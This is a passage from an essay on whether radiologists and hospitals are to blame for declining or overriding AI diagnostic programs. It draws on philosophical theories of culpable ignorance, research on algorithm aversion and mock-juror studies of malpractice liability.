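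Her case is a problem for Rosen's theory. If she thinks, "I shouldn't do this, but I can't be bothered," he can blame her. But suppose she sincerely believes that her comfort matters more than her patients' lives. Rosen would count this as ignorance of how strong moral reasons are, and would excuse her unless she came to believe it by knowingly doing something wrong. The less she cares about her patients, the better her excuse becomes. Harman and Talbert's verdict is much easier to accept, because her indifference is what her patients would resent.

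Zimmerman adds that to be blameworthy, someone must have the wrongness of her act consciously in mind. A radiologist reading her fortieth scan is probably thinking about the scan rather than whether it is wrong to work without the algorithm. Other philosophers answer that background beliefs can also be among a person's reasons. Someone may go to the park partly because it is pleasant there, without thinking about that at the time. In the same way, the radiologist can ignore a risk she knows about without thinking of it each time.

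Whether a radiologist is to blame for never looking at the trial results depends on why she didn't look. If she avoided them because she suspected they would force her to change her habits, she has what Thomas Aquinas called affected ignorance, which is ignorance chosen to provide an excuse. Even Rosen would blame her, as long as she knew she ought to look. If she was simply incurious for years, FitzPatrick would blame her but Levy would not.

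The theories disagree most about a simple lapse. Suppose the hospital emailed her the trial results in a week when two colleagues were ill, and she meant to read them but forgot. Sher could blame her, as he blames Alessandra. Harman and Talbert would find no lack of concern, and FitzPatrick would find no vice. Forgetting seems a good excuse for a few weeks but a poor one for five years, because someone who cared about her patients would have had many occasions to remember by then.

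A radiologist whose training never mentioned such programs, and whose hospital told her nothing, had no reason to look for them. Much of the blame belongs to her teachers and managers instead.

One radiologist doubts the evidence because all the program's trials used another make of scanner, and she thinks the program may do badly on hers. Even if she turns out to be wrong, she is not to blame under any theory in the table. She took the care that a reasonable person would take, so she was not negligent.

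But her doubt may not excuse everything she does. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero argues that someone who is unsure whether an act is permissible can be to blame for doing it, even if her uncertainty is not her fault, because people should be cautious when they might do harm. Doubts about the program are a reason not to rely on its all-clears, but a weaker reason not to look at its flags after reading the scan herself. If she asks the hospital to test the program on its own scans and the results are good, she needs a new reason for leaving it off.

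Some doubts aren't entirely sincere. A radiologist whose colleagues scoff at the program may talk herself into agreeing with them because she wants to fit in, while still believing deep down that it would help her patients. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar example, in which a woman wants to be accepted by friends who say that nobody has a duty to pay taxes. She comes to believe this consciously but not deep down, and some philosophers think her deeper belief is enough to make her blameworthy. A radiologist can test her own doubts by asking whether she would accept evidence of the same quality if it favoured working alone.

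**The radiologist who thinks she is an exception** is the hardest to judge, and probably the most common. Like the shipowner, she has had a run of apparent successes, and like Potter, she would demand better evidence from anyone else. So on FitzPatrick's account, she is clearly to blame if she could have had her readings checked and never did. Harman and Talbert would probably be more lenient, because she cares about her patients and her mistake is a factual one, about how many cancers she misses. But her lack of interest in finding out makes her concern harder to believe.

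The bail study weakens her excuse in one way. Most judges who overrode the algorithm did worse than it, so a professional who has read the study can't treat her own confidence as much evidence of skill. But the study also strengthens her excuse, because even the researchers couldn't identify the better judges. If she has asked for an audit and its results are good but inconclusive, she has done what she can, and it would be harsh to blame her for a mistake that an expert statistician couldn't have ruled out.

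### Whether a common bias excuses

Some people refuse algorithms because they have seen one make a mistake. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this tendency "algorithm aversion". In their experiments, people could earn money by basing forecasts on either a statistical model or a person. Those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person. People lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made similar mistakes.

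Later research shows that this isn't a general dislike of machines. Dietvorst and his colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that ordinary people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The preference was weaker among experts and when the alternative was the participant's own judgment. Both conditions apply to a radiologist. Radiologists can also trust programs too much, as the experiments on automation bias showed.

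Aversion to an algorithm can come from ordinary experience. Suppose a radiologist tries a program for a few months. It misses five cancers, and she catches three of them. She also dismisses several cancers that it correctly flags, but nobody discovers her mistakes until the women develop symptoms, perhaps at another hospital, so from what she has seen, she is better than the program.

A bias that most people share makes a mistake easier to understand and is some evidence that the mistake doesn't come from unusual arrogance or indifference. The bias would excuse a radiologist more fully if she couldn't notice or correct it, but professionals can correct this one by counting the program's errors and their own on the same scans. A radiologist who knows about the bias and still relies on three memorable failures by the program is a little like a driver who knows that alcohol makes people overconfident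 but trusts his feeling that he is fit to drive.

Levy would object that people can't see their own biases. Individuals often can't, but a hospital can see the pattern across its staff. It can show staff the cases they missed alongside those the program missed, and make clear that they are free to disagree with the program. If it does neither, it shares responsibility for a predictable mistake.

### How laypeople assign blame

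In 2025 Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues tested what people think of a doctor who disagreed with an algorithm. They asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in imaginary lawsuits. The two cases, described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, were about a missed brain bleed and a missed abnormality in the chest. The table gives the results for the brain bleed.

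| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

People judged the radiologist more harshly for disagreeing with a program that turned out to be right. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as infallible, and that learning its error rates makes them more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it.

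A follow-up, published in March 2026, used the same case with 282 new participants. In every version, the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist wrongly decided that there was no bleed. Some participants read about a radiologist who looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and others about one who read it both before and after (Penn State, *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*). According to the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 people (75%) sided with the patient after a single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) after two. The lower figure is close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment, but the comparison is rough because the two experiments had different participants.

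Reading a scan before seeing the AI's result also helps radiologists keep their skill and resist automation bias, so it may protect patients as well as the radiologist in court. But Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, warns that fear of blame discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI. Patients then undergo unnecessary tests that everyone pays for.

Neither study tested refusal. The participants who heard nothing about AI didn't know whether the radiologist had an AI program and had chosen not to use it. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* acknowledges the same limitation. Its participants judged a doctor more reasonable if she gave standard treatment, and also if she followed the AI's advice, but every doctor in the experiment had received advice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* repeated the finding with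 American laypeople and extended it to German physicians.

Some older experiments, with much simpler tools, did include people who used no aid. In *Physician evaluation following medical errors* (2006), 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates read about a doctor whose patient had come to harm. They judged a doctor who had defied a computer's advice to be about as much at fault as one who hadn't used a computer. They judged the doctor less at fault if he had agreed with the computer or had followed it against his own opinion.

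*The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2008) describes a more realistic test, in which a national sample of adults was sent a DVD of a malpractice trial about suspected appendicitis. In some versions, the doctor had used a score based on the patient's symptoms, and in others he hadn't. Using the score made no difference to whether jurors thought he had met the standard of care. Jurors who found him liable wanted to punish him more if he had used the score and defied it. An earlier summary of the study, *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2006), which had 655 usable responses, reported instead that jurors were more likely to rule against a doctor who ignored a high score, which indicated that appendicitis was probable. The two accounts agree about punishment, so that result is more secure.

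Auditors may face a similar pattern. Lowe and colleagues gave actual jurors an imaginary lawsuit over a failed audit. If the auditor's decision aid was highly reliable, jurors held him more responsible for overriding it than for not using it, and less responsible if he had relied on it, even though it was wrong. If the aid was unreliable, it made almost no difference to how responsible they held him.

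These experiments suggest that people don't blame someone more for working without an aid than for defying one, and may blame him less. But nobody seems to have tested how jurors would judge a defendant who knew that a more accurate tool was at hand and turned it down. A patient's lawyer would certainly tell jurors about the refusal, and they might then react quite differently.

Even a radiologist who cared only about lawsuits would have little reason to leave the program off. She is more likely to lose a suit over a missed cancer if she dismissed a correct flag (75%) than if she worked alone (56%), but the program would also help her find cancers she would otherwise miss. Suppose she misses 15 cancers alone, the program would flag 5 of those, every patient sues, and juries behave as they did in the brain bleed case. She loses about 8.4 cases if she works alone and about 8.8 if she consults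 the program but dismisses all 5 correct flags. If she accepts one of the flags, she loses 8, and if she accepts all 5, she loses 5.

Complaints so far also seem to be about using AI. Sánchez cites a September 2026 report that NHS Resolution had received its first claims in which the use of AI in a patient's care may have been a factor. The report also said that the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, had received referrals about doctors misusing AI. Patients whose doctors didn't use AI may not know they have anything to complain about.

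### The hospital's share of the blame

If patients come to harm because a hospital never bought a program, any blame belongs mainly to the people who decided against buying it or never considered it.

Those people often have fewer excuses than a radiologist. In the time it takes her to see 100 cancers, a hospital with ten radiologists sees 1,000. If they miss 15% on average, the hospital can estimate that rate to within about 2 percentage points, whereas one radiologist's estimate of her own miss rate could easily be off by 7. The hospital can also run the program on old scans, compare prices, and pay someone to read the trials, so it can't use a lack of time as an excuse.

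Price alone would be a weak excuse for declining the program in the screening example, because the harm it prevents far outweighs its cost. But a hospital with a fixed budget could reasonably spend the money on something that does even more good, such as an extra nurse, and declining the program would then not be negligent. A hospital that had never compared the two would be harder to defend.

The problem of ignorance also arises when we blame a hospital, because the relevant knowledge may be spread among its staff. A radiologist may know about the trial, the finance office may know the price, and the technicians may know that the program works with their scanners, yet nobody puts these facts together. Rosen and Zimmerman might not find anyone who knowingly did wrong. Sher's question is more useful here, because the hospital should have known, and could have if it had made someone responsible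 for checking. The harm comes from people's failure to consider a machine, so this case differs from the responsibility gap that Matthias described, which arises from a machine's unpredictable behaviour.

The hospital is still responsible after it buys the program. If it installs the program without testing it locally or training anyone, it gives a radiologist grounds for doubt, and she may be reasonable to leave the program off. If it tests the program, shares the results and gives her time to use it, she has far less excuse. Managers who then notice that she never switches it on, and say nothing, are also at fault. Their silence doesn't reduce her blame, since two people can each be fully to blame for the same harm.

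A radiologist without a program who has read a good trial of one can tell her managers about it. If they ignore her, she has a strong defence against any later accusation that she should have used the program. Her position is different if she sits on the committee that chooses equipment. If she votes against a good program because she dislikes having her work checked, she helps to deny it to every patient the hospital screens, including those whose scans her colleagues would gladly have used it to read.
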